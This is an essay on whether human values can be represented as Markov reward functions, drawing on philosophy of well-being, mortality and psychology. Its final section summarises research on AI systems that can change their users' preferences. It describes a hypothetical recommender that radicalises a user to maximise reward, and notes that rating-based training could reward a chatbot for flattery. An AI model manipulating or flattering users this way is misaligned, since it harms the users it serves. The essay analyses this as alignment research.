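Velleman argues that a life's value isn't the sum of its momentary well-being, but a reward doesn't have to measure momentary well-being. A modeller could give a happy year in a repaired marriage a higher reward than an equally happy year in a new one. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues shows what a Markov reward can't do, and it has a simple consequence for careers, though they don't apply it to careers themselves.

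Suppose a woman is equally able to become a violinist or a surgeon. Whichever career she trains for, she would rather succeed in that one than in the other. She wants her success to come from what she worked for, and there is nothing irrational about that.

Let $A$ be success as a violinist, $B$ success as a surgeon, and $t$ a period of training. By the theorem, a Markov reward requires $u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$, and the same for $B$. If we subtract one equation from the other, the reward for the training cancels:

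$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr).$$

If she prefers $A$ after training as a violinist, the left side must be positive. Since $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, $u(A)$ must be greater than $u(B)$. If she prefers $B$ after training as a surgeon, the left side must be negative, so $u(A)$ must be less than $u(B)$. These requirements contradict each other, so no Markov reward over these events can represent her preferences.

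Allowing $\gamma(t)$ to be greater than 1 doesn't help, because multiplying by a positive number preserves the order of preferences. A negative value would reverse the whole order, including the preference for success over failure. Suppose that success as a violinist has a utility of 10, success as a surgeon 5 and failure at either 0. If training as a surgeon multiplied these later utilities by −1, they would become −10, −5 and 0. She would then prefer surgery to the violin, as she should, but she would prefer failure to both.

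The daughter who wanted to visit her mother on exactly one day of the weekend had preferences with the same structure as the violinist's. Anyone who wants to finish what they started, repair a particular friendship or see a particular child grow up is likely to have such preferences too.

### Writing the past into the state

The standard reply is the one that worked for the weekend visits, which is to put the past into the state. The reward for each success can then depend on what the woman trained for:

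| | After training as a violinist | After training as a surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Success as a violinist | 10 | 4 |
| Success as a surgeon | 4 | 10 |

Bowling and colleagues suggest the same remedy for an agent that dislikes variable results and therefore needs to remember an earlier piece of luck.

It works for the marriages as well. Suppose making a success of the first marriage fully redeems the ten bad years, which lowered the total by 20. We can leave the rewards for those years as they are and add 20 in the year the marriage recovers. The life with one marriage then scores 150 and the life with two scores 130. The bonus mustn't be more than 20, though, or a person who maximised the total would have a reason to seek out ten bad years to redeem them.

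So Velleman's examples leave open whether a life's value can be written as a sum of rewards, but they show that those rewards can't all measure how well a person is doing at the time. The year the marriage recovers has a reward of 25 and the next year only 5, although the two years are equally happy. An economist who used these rewards to measure each year's welfare would badly misjudge the year of the recovery.

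Keeping the whole past in the state would again require an enormous number of rewards. If each year can be one of ten kinds, there are $10^{70}$ possible 70-year lives. Roughly $10^{11}$ people have ever lived, so even a complete record of everyone's life would cover almost none of the possibilities.

The reward function would need far fewer rewards if only certain connections matter. On Dorsey's account, these are mainly the connections between events and long-term projects. Suppose a person has five projects, each of which is unstarted, under way, achieved or abandoned. That makes $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. With ten kinds of year, there would be about 10,000 rewards, which a computer can handle easily. But the two marriages differ partly in how you regard the first ten years, and a list of projects might not record that. It would be difficult to decide in advance which facts about the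 past will matter, especially since people often find out only later what a period of their life meant to them.

### Whether moments can carry the value of a story

Dorsey defends a philosophical version of the same reply. He thinks how good a moment is for someone can depend on its relations to other moments. His example is the Heisman Trophy, an award for the best player in American college football. Someone who wandered into the ceremony and won the trophy would benefit less at that moment than a player who had worked for it for years. If so, the value of each moment already reflects its place in the story, and we can add the moments up. He thinks the difference between this view and Velleman's matters little, because both can rank whole lives in the same way.

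Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, replies that the example shows that the past can affect how good a moment is, which is only half of what Dorsey needs. In the marriages, the later years redeem the earlier ones, so to put all of a story's value into its moments, Dorsey has to say that the future affects them too. He accepts this for O. J. Simpson and thinks the Heisman Trophy was worth less to Simpson when he won it because of his later disgrace. Brown imagines an athlete who wins the trophy after years of work and loses all their friends a year later by behaving insufferably at an anniversary party. It is hard to believe that losing their friends later meant the athlete was doing less well at the moment of winning. If Dorsey were right, we would also never know how well anyone was doing until their life was over.

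Brown's other objection is a dilemma about the original example, in which the stages of the rising life were worth 1, 2, 3 and those of the falling life 3, 2, 1. If those numbers leave out the value of the story, the true numbers might be 1, 2, 4 and 3, 2, 0.5, and the rising life is better because it has the larger sum. If the numbers already include the value of the story, the two lives are equally good, and the original judgement that the rising life is better was wrong. In both cases, Dorsey's view removes the reason people had for thinking that the shape of a life matters.

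These are serious problems for a theory of momentary well-being, but a history-based reward can avoid them. A modeller who agreed with Dorsey about Simpson could leave the reward for the trophy unchanged and subtract something in the year of the disgrace, which would give the life the same total as lowering the reward for the trophy.

In *A new well-being atomism* (2022), Hersch and Weltman similarly try to keep later events from affecting the value of the present moment. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, defines atomism as the view that momentary well-being is basic, depends only on that moment, and is added up without regard to the order of moments. Hersch and Weltman divide each moment's value into three parts, which come from what the person enjoys at the time, how the present looks in light of the past, and what the person expects or could reasonably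 expect. If an actor called Val wins an Academy Award in 2005 after toiling in obscurity since 1980, the fact of those years is part of Val's present situation and makes the award worth more.

This is close to including the past in the state, and it has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose a physicist dies before finishing his life's work, having trained students who could be expected to complete it. Hersch and Weltman accept that if a freak event stops the students, his life is no worse, because only his reasonable expectations count.

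Adding up the backward-looking part has a further problem, which they don't discuss. They say that an achievement can go on contributing at every later moment. Suppose having won a prize adds 1 a year. If two people both die at 80, the one who won at 30 gains 50 and the one who won at 75 gains only 5. This favours an early peak, the opposite of what people who prefer the rising life think.

Hersch and Weltman could answer by changing the scores they give to moments. They do this elsewhere, for example by scoring very good moments so highly that no barely tolerable life, however long, can reach the same total. But if we can always change the scores to match our judgement of the whole life, the scores don't explain that judgement. This resembles the triviality objection to history-based rewards.

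### The James Dean effect

Most of these arguments rely on judgements about imaginary lives, and psychologists have found that such judgements can be odd. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which people rated life stories. In one design, which Daniel Kahneman describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, participants read about Jen, who died instantly and painlessly in a car accident after an extremely happy life of 30 or 60 years. In other versions she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than the earlier ones. Participants rated how desirable her life was and how much total happiness it contained.

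Doubling the length of Jen's life made no difference to either rating. Adding the five pleasant years lowered both, which Diener and his co-authors call the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. In the reverse case, which they call the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, people rated a terrible life as more desirable if it continued for some moderately bad years.

The table compares these ratings with a sum of invented yearly values: 8 for a very happy year, 2 for a mildly pleasant one, −4 for a moderately bad one and −8 for a terrible one.

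| Life | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 very happy years | 240 | 8 |
| 60 very happy years | 480 | 8 |
| 30 very happy years, then 5 mildly pleasant ones | 250 | 7.1 |
| 30 terrible years | −240 | −8 |
| 30 terrible years, then 5 moderately bad ones | −260 | −7.4 |

The ratings go against the totals in every comparison but fit the averages. They would also fit a rule that weights the ending heavily, which is how Diener and his co-authors interpret them. Neither rule requires people to think about how the parts of a life are connected.

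Some of these judgements must be mistakes, because the participants were rating the total happiness in a life, and five extra pleasant years can't reduce it. It is also hard to believe that 30 extra years of great happiness would be worth nothing to Jen. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of life stories could score a happy life higher if the person dies before things become merely pleasant.

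People may therefore be making a mistake when they prefer the rising life to the falling one, by giving too much weight to how a life ends. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* extends the finding to events after a person's death, which can't change any moment the person experienced. These ratings could also be a mistake, or they could show that people care about what becomes of a life's work.

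The marriages are better evidence for Velleman's view. The two lives are equally long and have the same ten bad years and thirty good ones, so neither averaging nor giving extra weight to the ending could make one seem better than the other.

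## The view that values depend on life being finite

Velleman's example of two marriages suggests that a life's value depends on how its parts are connected. Other philosophers think it also depends on the life ending. Bernard Williams, Samuel Scheffler and Martin Hägglund argue, in different ways, that people who couldn't die would stop caring about the good things in life, or could never have cared about them at all.

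### The Makropulos case

In 1973, Williams published an essay about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Her father gave her an elixir of life, and in Williams's telling, she has been 42 for 300 years. She is bored and cold, and nothing gives her joy. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Williams thinks she ended up this way because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her, not because she was unlucky.

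Williams's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one that a person has on the assumption that they will go on living. A woman who wants to die may still want pain relief for as long as she is alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to see a grandchild grow up, gives a person a reason to go on living. Williams thinks that anyone with a settled character who lived for ever would eventually run out of categorical desires. They could acquire new ones by becoming a very different person, but Papademas (2026) explains in *Mortality, Meaning, and the End of Philosophy* that this would defeat the purpose of living for ever as themselves.

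Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, reply that some pleasures are repeatable. Climbing a mountain to prove you can do it may be satisfying only once, but people go back to good food, music and sex all their lives. Such pleasures, if spaced out and varied, might give someone a reason to go on living indefinitely. One example comes from the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for 62 years. This example is weak, because wanting a drink when you are thirsty is the kind of desire that Williams calls conditional. Music is a better example, since a person might want to be alive next year to hear more of it.

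Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin don't think a life of repeated pleasures would contain everything people care about. They also point to projects that concern other people or the world, such as curing diseases, and new diseases keep appearing. By the time an immortal reader had finished every interesting novel on a list, people would have written many more. They suspect their opponents imagine life as a library with a fixed number of books.

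The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that after billions of works of art, even new ones would no longer be new in a way that could engage us. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that art gives us more than information, which might run out. It would be very odd to say that you have had many friends and so have nothing left to gain from friendship.

This is a good reply to the claim that boredom is inevitable, but it doesn't show how likely boredom is. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's argument, in which a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

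### Scarce time and things that can be lost

Scheffler sympathises with Williams but has a different worry, which would apply even to an immortal who was never bored. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he accepts that fearing death is reasonable but argues that living for ever would undermine our confidence that what we do is worthwhile. He thinks this confidence depends both on our own deaths and on other people living on after us.

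In *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, Ferrero (2015) quotes Scheffler's reasons before criticising them. One is that a human life has stages, from birth through maturity to decline and death, each with its own tasks and rewards. Another is that ideas such as danger, illness and safety get much of their meaning from the fact that we can die at any moment. Scheffler's main reason is that time is scarce. Because we can't do everything, we have to decide what is worth doing, and he doubts that values would guide us much, or at all, if we never had to. According to the Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox*, he considers a moderate scarcity of time a condition of value. If so, a life of many thousands of years might be a problem too, even if it ended.

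In his 2025 book *One Life to Lead*, Scheffler says that valuing something takes emotional investment as well as the belief that it is valuable, and nobody can invest emotionally in everything. But this limit doesn't seem to come from death, because an immortal person who could be close to only a few people at a time would still have to choose them.

In *Why Mortality Makes Us Free*, Hägglund (2023) goes further than Scheffler, arguing that we can be concerned about something only if it can go wrong or be lost. An activity that nothing could stop wouldn't need anyone to keep it going, so it wouldn't make sense for anyone to call it their own. He thinks an eternal activity has no place for a person who could be bored, so boredom isn't his objection to heaven. He also thinks that people who believed they would live forever couldn't understand what it means to do something sooner rather than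 later.

This last claim is hard to accept. If an immortal woman's house is on fire and her son is inside, she has a strong reason to act now. Hägglund conflates two kinds of finitude, the possibility of losing what we love and the certainty of our own death. The possibility of losing her son could explain her concern for him even if she herself will never die.

Caring deeply about something may not require that it can be lost, only that the person's own relationship to it is at risk. Restall's *finitude, eternity, love, the good & martin hägglund's this life* (2024) describes an imaginary mathematician who devotes a lifetime to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nothing the mathematician does can make the conjecture true or false, or harm the numbers it is about, but the attempt to understand them can fail. The mathematician still grows old and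 dies, though, so the example doesn't show that an immortal could care in the same way.

### Scarcity without death

Ferrero thinks Scheffler describes human values well but traces them to the wrong kind of limit. Ferrero pictures a life as a path through a space of possible states. Each choice leads towards some states and away from others, some of which can never be reached again. If nothing on the chosen path can replace what was lost, he calls the loss a permanent opportunity cost, and he calls a world that imposes such costs structurally scarce. In his view, this scarcity is what gives us urgency, difficult decisions and regret.

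Death usually makes opportunities scarce, but Ferrero argues that either can occur without the other. A man who has only a few options, which all stay open, and enough time to try them all before he dies loses nothing by choosing one first. An immortal woman who misses her daughter's childhood, however, can never go back to it. Some losses don't require scarcity at all, since pain and betrayal are bad when they happen, whatever comes later.

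The obvious objection is that in infinite time everything possible will eventually happen, so an immortal never loses anything. The philosopher Todd May had to choose between philosophy and writing novels, and thinks that an immortal could do one and then the other. Ferrero answers that infinite time doesn't guarantee this, because events could repeat in a cycle or keep moving in new directions without ever returning. He is right about the mathematics, since the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on never ends and never returns to 1.

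Ferrero offers this as a conjecture about what we can coherently imagine, not as a proof. He doesn't claim that such a life would be good. All the paths might be terrible, or the good things might run out. He claims only that we can make sense of wanting to live for ever, and so can reasonably regret that we won't.

Ferrero also doubts that a life needs its later stages. We can imagine staying at maturity indefinitely, and decline seems a regrettable fact about our bodies more than a source of our values. Some philosophers reply that a life is a story and a story needs an ending. Ferrero thinks a story can resolve without stopping, like music in which each harmonic resolution leads into the next. For example, when two friends make up after a quarrel, that episode is complete, but the friendship continues.

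He also doesn't think a person has to fit a whole life into one story. People try to make their plans and commitments consistent over a limited stretch of time, which moves forward as they get older. At 50, most of us no longer feel bound by what we planned at 15. An immortal could live the same way, always connected to the recent past and near future. This partly answers Williams's worry about changing too much, although it may not satisfy someone who wants to survive with the same character.

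Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin have another answer to the worry that immortals would keep putting things off. They distinguish true immortality, in which nothing can kill you, from medical immortality, in which you never age or fall fatally ill but can still die in an accident. The longevity researcher Steven Austad calculated that medical immortals would live 5,775 years on average. They would still have to be careful crossing the road, and couldn't assume that there would always be time. This is a good defence of a very long life, but the urgency still comes from the danger of death, so Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin in effect concede much of what Scheffler says about a life that could never end.

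### A deadline in a decision process

None of these philosophers discusses reward functions. Translating their disagreement into a Markov decision process is an interpretation, but a natural one, because Ferrero describes paths through a space of states.

The simplest model of a finite life is a finite horizon, a fixed number of steps after which no more reward arrives. If $V_n(s)$ is the highest expected total available from state $s$ with $n$ steps left, then, without discounting,

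$$V_n(s) = \max_a \bigl( r(s,a) + E[V_{n-1}(s')] \bigr), \qquad V_0(s) = 0.$$

The reward $r(s,a)$ doesn't depend on $n$. The deadline is part of the environment, like the chance of a job offer, but it still affects which action is best.

Suppose a retired man loves Chekhov. Each month of reading him in translation has a reward of 3. He could instead spend 20 months learning Russian, with no reward during that time, and then each month of reading Chekhov in Russian would have a reward of 5.

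| Months left | Read in translation | Learn Russian first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | Translation |
| 50 | 150 | 150 | Equal |
| 200 | 600 | 900 | Russian |

The man's rewards are the same in every row. He would give up the 6 he could have had from the translations if he studied Russian with two months left, and the 900 he could have had by learning Russian if he stuck to translations with 200 months left. The example captures Scheffler's point that limited time forces people to set priorities, without assigning death a positive or negative reward.

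Now suppose the man will live for ever. Both totals are infinite, so we need another way to compare them. If we use the long-run average per month, learning Russian gives 5 whether he starts today or in a thousand years. He never has a reason to start this month, but if he puts it off every month, he never learns and his average stays at 3. This is very close to Papademas's worry that without a time limit people can always defer their projects. The result depends on using averages, though. If we compare running totals instead, each month of delay puts him another 2 behind, and he never makes it up.

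Ferrero's scarcity is also easy to add to the model. If the only Russian teacher is leaving for good next month, the immortal man must start now or average 3 for ever instead of 5. His choice has permanent consequences even though he will never die. In the formal model, irreversible changes can therefore have some of the same effects on choices as death.

A fixed date of death is unrealistic. If a person instead faces a constant chance of dying each year, the chance of surviving the year acts as a discount factor. A 2 per cent chance of death multiplies next year's expected reward by 0.98 and leaves an average of 50 years to live. For Austad's medical immortals, the factor is about 0.9998. Someone who ignores the distant future may therefore be impatient, or may expect to die before then.

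The example leaves out the central claim of Scheffler and Hägglund, who doubt that reading Chekhov in Russian would matter to the man in the same way, or at all, if his time were unlimited. In the example, the reading is worth 5 a month however long he has. That presupposes that they are wrong, so the example can't be evidence against them. To represent their view, a modeller would have to let the reward itself depend on whether life ends. The reward might be, say, 5 for a man with 200 months left and 0 for a man who can't die.

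An observer who infers rewards from behaviour can get them wrong by misjudging how long a person expects to live. Suppose the man has 40 months left and reads translations, which give him a total of 120 instead of the 100 he would get by learning Russian first. An observer who thinks he has 200 months will conclude that reading in Russian is worth at most 3.33 a month to him, because otherwise he would have learned the language. An observer who knows he has 40 will conclude only that it is worth at most 6. The first observer can correct the mistake by finding out how long the man expects to live.

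If Scheffler is right, knowing the horizon isn't enough to infer the reward function, because everyone we can observe is mortal. A reward function that falls to zero when time is unlimited fits their choices exactly as well as one that stays the same, so we can't tell from their behaviour which is correct. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin point out that people already live much longer than their ancestors did without losing their motivation, citing life expectancies in the most developed countries of about 47 years in 1900 and 76 by the end of the century. This is some evidence that values persist over a longer horizon, but much of the increase came from fewer deaths in childhood, and 76 years is still short compared with 5,775.

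The difference between the two functions is irrelevant when a machine helps the retired man plan his next 40 months. It would matter if he asked the machine whether to take a drug that stopped him from ageing.

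## The view that human motivation is not a fixed reward

In most of the examples so far, people's circumstances changed but what they cared about didn't. The retired man liked Chekhov just as much with 2 months left as with 200. Real people lose interest in authors, take up causes and come to love children they never planned to have. Even at a single moment, what a person enjoys, wants, approves of and chooses can all differ. Anyone who thinks people have a reward function therefore has to say which of these it describes, and at what time.

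### The signal, the desire, the judgement and the choice

When the man who passes the bakery eats a doughnut, his brain produces a signal that makes him more likely to repeat what he just did. Over time he has acquired a desire for doughnuts. If you ask him, he may say he would be better off without them, but he buys one on eight days out of ten. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from his purchases, and researchers often describe that function as what he values.

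Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, uses "reward function" to mean an innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad for the purposes of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact are rewards, and injury and illness have negative values. Ice cream, books and particular friendships aren't rewards in this sense, because people have to learn to value them.

Butlin then asks whether a life with a lot of this reward would be good. If social reward requires real friends and relatives, such a life would include plenty to eat, good relationships and little physical suffering. Knowledge and achievement seem to be missing, but some researchers think making progress in learning is itself rewarding, so a high-reward life might contain them too.

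There are also reasons to doubt that a reward function can capture human values. Brains generate their own reward signals, so an electrode might produce a high-reward life with no friends or learning, much like Nozick's experience machine. Brains also seem to have several systems for learning what is valuable, and if each has its own reward function, a person doesn't have a single one. A person may not have a reward function at all if reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice.

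Even if the brain learns from a fixed signal, the person needn't be trying to maximise it. The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy leads to reward. Once the child can predict the reward accurately, the brain has no prediction error left to correct, and the desire for candy stays as it is. Years later, the child finds out that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. That knowledge alone doesn't create a desire for the signals, because the thought of candy already predicts the reward. This is a theory, not an experimental result, but it would explain why most people care about things besides feeling good.

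De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that IRL recovers a person's preferences and not the reward that produced them. In his example, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccine. She doesn't find being vaccinated rewarding. She values it because she doesn't want flu. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

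where $r(o)$ is what $o$ is worth to her in itself, and $\text{Impact}(o, x_i)$ is how much $o$ improves her prospects with regard to another outcome $x_i$. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth $-4 - (-10) = 6$, although its own reward is 0. An observer who records a reward of 6 for being vaccinated will predict her choice correctly this year. But if she becomes immune, the observer will still expect her to get the vaccine, when it is now worth nothing to her.

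His conclusion is too strong for a model that includes flu as a state, because the Bellman equations can then derive the value of the vaccine from the value of avoiding flu. But someone has to know that flu belongs in the model. As with reward shaping, Miriam's choice this year fits a reward for the vaccine just as well as a penalty for the flu.

De Font-Reaulx thinks the way values depend on each other can also help an observer infer them. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He doesn't need to see the cousin avoid one, because this follows from wanting to stay healthy. A machine could similarly infer some values from others, including values about disasters that have never happened.

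### Wanting, liking and expecting to be happy

Psychologists have found that wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate processes in the brain. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments on rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they licked their lips as much as normal rats do when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, without any sign that they liked it more. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave milkshakes normal ratings even when they were apathetic about getting them.

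In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug and another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An observer who inferred a preference for cocaine would predict their behaviour correctly, even though the users noticed neither the pleasure nor the preference.

The experiments prove that wanting and liking can separate, but they don't show how often this happens in everyday life. The 2025 review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats such cases as departures from the norm, which often involve drugs or other interference with dopamine. Normally, people want things roughly in proportion to how rewarding they are.

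Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that a machine should give more weight to what people like, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. But people also choose things they don't expect to enjoy, for reasons unrelated to compulsion.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people about choices such as one between two jobs. One job pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and the other pays $140,000 but allows only 6. They asked which option people would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. Where the same people answered both questions, the answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. The disagreements mostly went in one direction, as the results for students at Cornell University show. (The percentages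 leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.)

| Option students would choose | Option they expected to make them happier | Share of students | Share with the reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | More sleep | 23% | 1% |
| More selective college | More sociable college | 22% | 3% |
| Practical career | Following their interests | 35% | 3% |
| Saving the airfare | Visiting family | 12% | 5% |
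| Orange | Apple | 3% | 2% |

More than half of the students who expected to be happier following their interests would still choose the practical career. A machine that learned from that majority's choices would steer them towards a different career than one that learned from their predictions of happiness.

The students may be making a mistake, or they may care about other things as well as their own happiness. Benjamin and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but people's sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain choices that expected happiness didn't. The students could still be making a mistake, for example by overrating status. The choices were also hypothetical, and the students might be wrong about what would make them happy.

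### Preferences that don't exist yet

De Font-Reaulx defines a person's values as how they would judge outcomes if they encountered them, so those values include attitudes to things the person has never thought about. This makes sense for scorpions, but less so if people construct their preferences from reasons, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues believe, and different reasons come to mind on different occasions. According to the forum post, the same plan can seem attractive when a person thinks about it in one way and unattractive when they think about it in another. The person may then have no preference for an observer to discover until something settles how they think about the plan.

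Sotala gives the example of American property law, which traditionally held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have allowed landowners to sue airlines for trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Disputes before aeroplanes could show that people wanted to control their property, but not how much they would mind a plane passing far overhead. To answer that, someone had to ask why ownership extended upwards.

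Some experiences change the standard by which a person judges them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what having a child will be like for them until they have one, and that it may change what they care about. Suppose a woman now rates a life without children at 60 and a life with them at 40. If she has a child, she will rate the life without children at 20 and the life with them at 90. She will be glad of her choice either way. The 60 and the 90 come from different reward functions, and nothing so far puts them on the same scale, so she can't compare them to decide whether to have the child.

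In Paul's example, the woman's values change as a result of what she does. The philosopher Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who set out to change their values. A student takes a course in classical music because she hopes to come to love the music, though for now it mostly bores her. Callard thinks such a student acts on a reason she knows she only partly understands. A defender of reward functions could say that the student already wants to become a music lover, and give that desire a number. This would explain why she enrolled, but she can't yet say what is so good about the music, and finding out is part of what she wants.

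### Goals that people choose for themselves

People also adopt goals that nothing in their circumstances requires. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes an experiment in which a box of stickers stood at the end of a spiral taped on the floor. Young children all walked straight to the box when told to fetch the stickers, but most followed the spiral when told to play. Adults adopt such goals too. Bruce Masters, for example, holds a world record for visiting 46,495 pubs. An observer who assumed a fixed reward function might miss that these goals were adopted, and infer instead that the children like walking in circles and that Masters visited the pubs because he was thirsty.

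In Gershman's model, an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but it chooses the goal itself. An agent that simply wanted as much reward as possible would keep choosing whatever was closest and easiest. He therefore proposes that it should choose the goal $g$ with the highest expected prediction error,

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s).$$

Here $V_g(s)$ is the average return the agent would actually get by pursuing goal $g$ from state $s$, and $\hat V_g(s)$ is the return it currently predicts. Suppose a child can do a handstand almost every time and knows it, so both values are 0.9. For a backflip, which the child can't do at all, both are 0. For a cartwheel, the true value is 0.6, but the child predicts only 0.2. The child picks the cartwheel because it has the largest difference, 0.4. As the child practises, the prediction catches up, the difference shrinks to 0, and the child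 moves on to something else.

This fits evidence that people prefer tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. The child can't calculate the difference directly, because a child who knew the true figure would correct the prediction. The child would instead have to learn from experience which kinds of goals tend to go better than expected. Gershman says the theory isn't yet a practical algorithm.

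The agent's goals keep changing, but the rule for choosing them doesn't, so the model is consistent with a fixed objective. Gershman notes that any such two-level model can become an ordinary MDP if the state includes enough information about the agent. He prefers two levels partly because the agent can then concentrate on one goal at a time, which takes much less computation.

Davidson and colleagues (2025), whose work Abel and Ho discuss, treat goals as small programs that produce rewards. For example, a child might invent a game that gives a point for each ball thrown into a bin from behind the sofa, up to ten throws. The program needs to store only the number of throws and where the child was standing, but it can score an enormous number of possible afternoons. So a reward that depends on the past can sometimes be short enough to write down. The child can also make a new game by changing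 one line, such as by awarding two points for a left-handed throw. We couldn't predict from a record of the child's past games which one they will invent tomorrow.

### An AI that can change the reward it serves

Other people and machines can also change what someone wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. An assistant that aims to satisfy her later self could also reassure her that her health is nothing to worry about, which would make her easier to please.

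A dynamic reward MDP models such cases by adding to the MDP a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world.

In their main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show a man named Bob conspiracy videos. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and if they stop, he goes back to normal. Ordinary Bob assigns a reward of 10 to a step without a video and −100 to a step with one. He wants the AI to avoid the videos even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, Bob assigns −100 to a step without a video and 100 to a step with one.

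Suppose there are ten steps and Bob starts out normal. If the AI never shows him a video, he collects 10 each time, or 100 in total. If it always does, and each step counts as Bob sees it at the time, the total is

$$-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800.$$

An AI that maximises this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if there are three or more steps. With only two, it would leave him alone, because showing him the videos scores $-100 + 100 = 0$ and leaving him alone scores 20. Always showing him the videos scores −1,000 if ordinary Bob's judgement counts throughout, and 1,000 if the judgement of Bob at the end counts.

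Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible definitions of alignment between an AI and a person whose rewards change, and applied them to Bob and several other people. Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet, but would hate the life if an AI persuaded him to take it up. Diana is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she has started.

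| What counts | Show Bob the videos? | Push Derek into poetry? | Nudge Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step, as the person sees it at the time | Yes | No | Yes |
| All steps, as the person sees them at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step | Yes |
| All steps, as the person sees them at the start | No | Yes | No |
| Each step, as the person would have seen it without the AI | No | Yes | No |
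| Each step as seen at the time, but the AI may not change the person | No | No | No |
| Only the next step, as the person sees it now | No | Yes | No |
| All steps, as seen by one self that the designer picks | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| Every possible self must do at least as well as without the AI | No | No | No |

Only two of the definitions protect both Bob and Derek without a designer choosing between their selves, and those two also leave Diana on the sofa. Across all their examples, Carroll and colleagues found that every definition either permits influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. They designed these simple cases to expose failures, so the results don't show how common the failures would be in practice. They think existing systems resemble some of the definitions. A video recommender that learns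 from clicks over a long period in effect judges each step by the user's view at the time. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to judging everything by their view at the end, which would reward the chatbot for flattering them.

Diana's rewards are identical to Bob's. When she is tired, she assigns a reward of 10 to being left alone and −100 to being nudged. Once she has energy, she assigns them −100 and 100. Many people would side with ordinary Bob over the conspiracy theorist, but with energetic Diana over tired Diana. No formula based only on the rewards can match both judgments.

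### One larger reward

The standard reply is to include Bob's state of mind in the environment's state, as with the violinist's training. Bob then has a single, unchanging reward function, and his conversion is just another event in the environment. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once someone has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories.

But the proof doesn't help anyone choose the rule. One fixed function scores a conspiracy video by Bob's judgement at the time he watches it, so the video gets 100 whenever he is a conspiracy theorist. Another always scores it by ordinary Bob's judgement, so it gets −100 whatever he believes. Both functions include his state of mind in the state, but they lead to opposite policies.

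The two Bobs disagree about the same video in the same circumstances. This problem didn't arise for the violinist, because she could rank all the combinations of training and success herself. It doesn't arise for hunger either. A man who has just eaten and a man who is starving can agree that a meal is worth more to the one who is starving, so a single function can represent them both.

Adding up the two Bobs' rewards to reach a compromise makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If ordinary Bob's rewards are multiplied by ten, to 100 and −1,000, his preferences stay the same. But always showing the videos now scores $-1{,}000 + 900 = -100$, and never showing them scores 1,000, so the AI should not show them. Carroll and colleagues argue against making ordinary Bob's objection larger on the grounds that he will have to live with the result for longer. If he can raise his number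 to get his way, they answer, so can the conspiracy theorist, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

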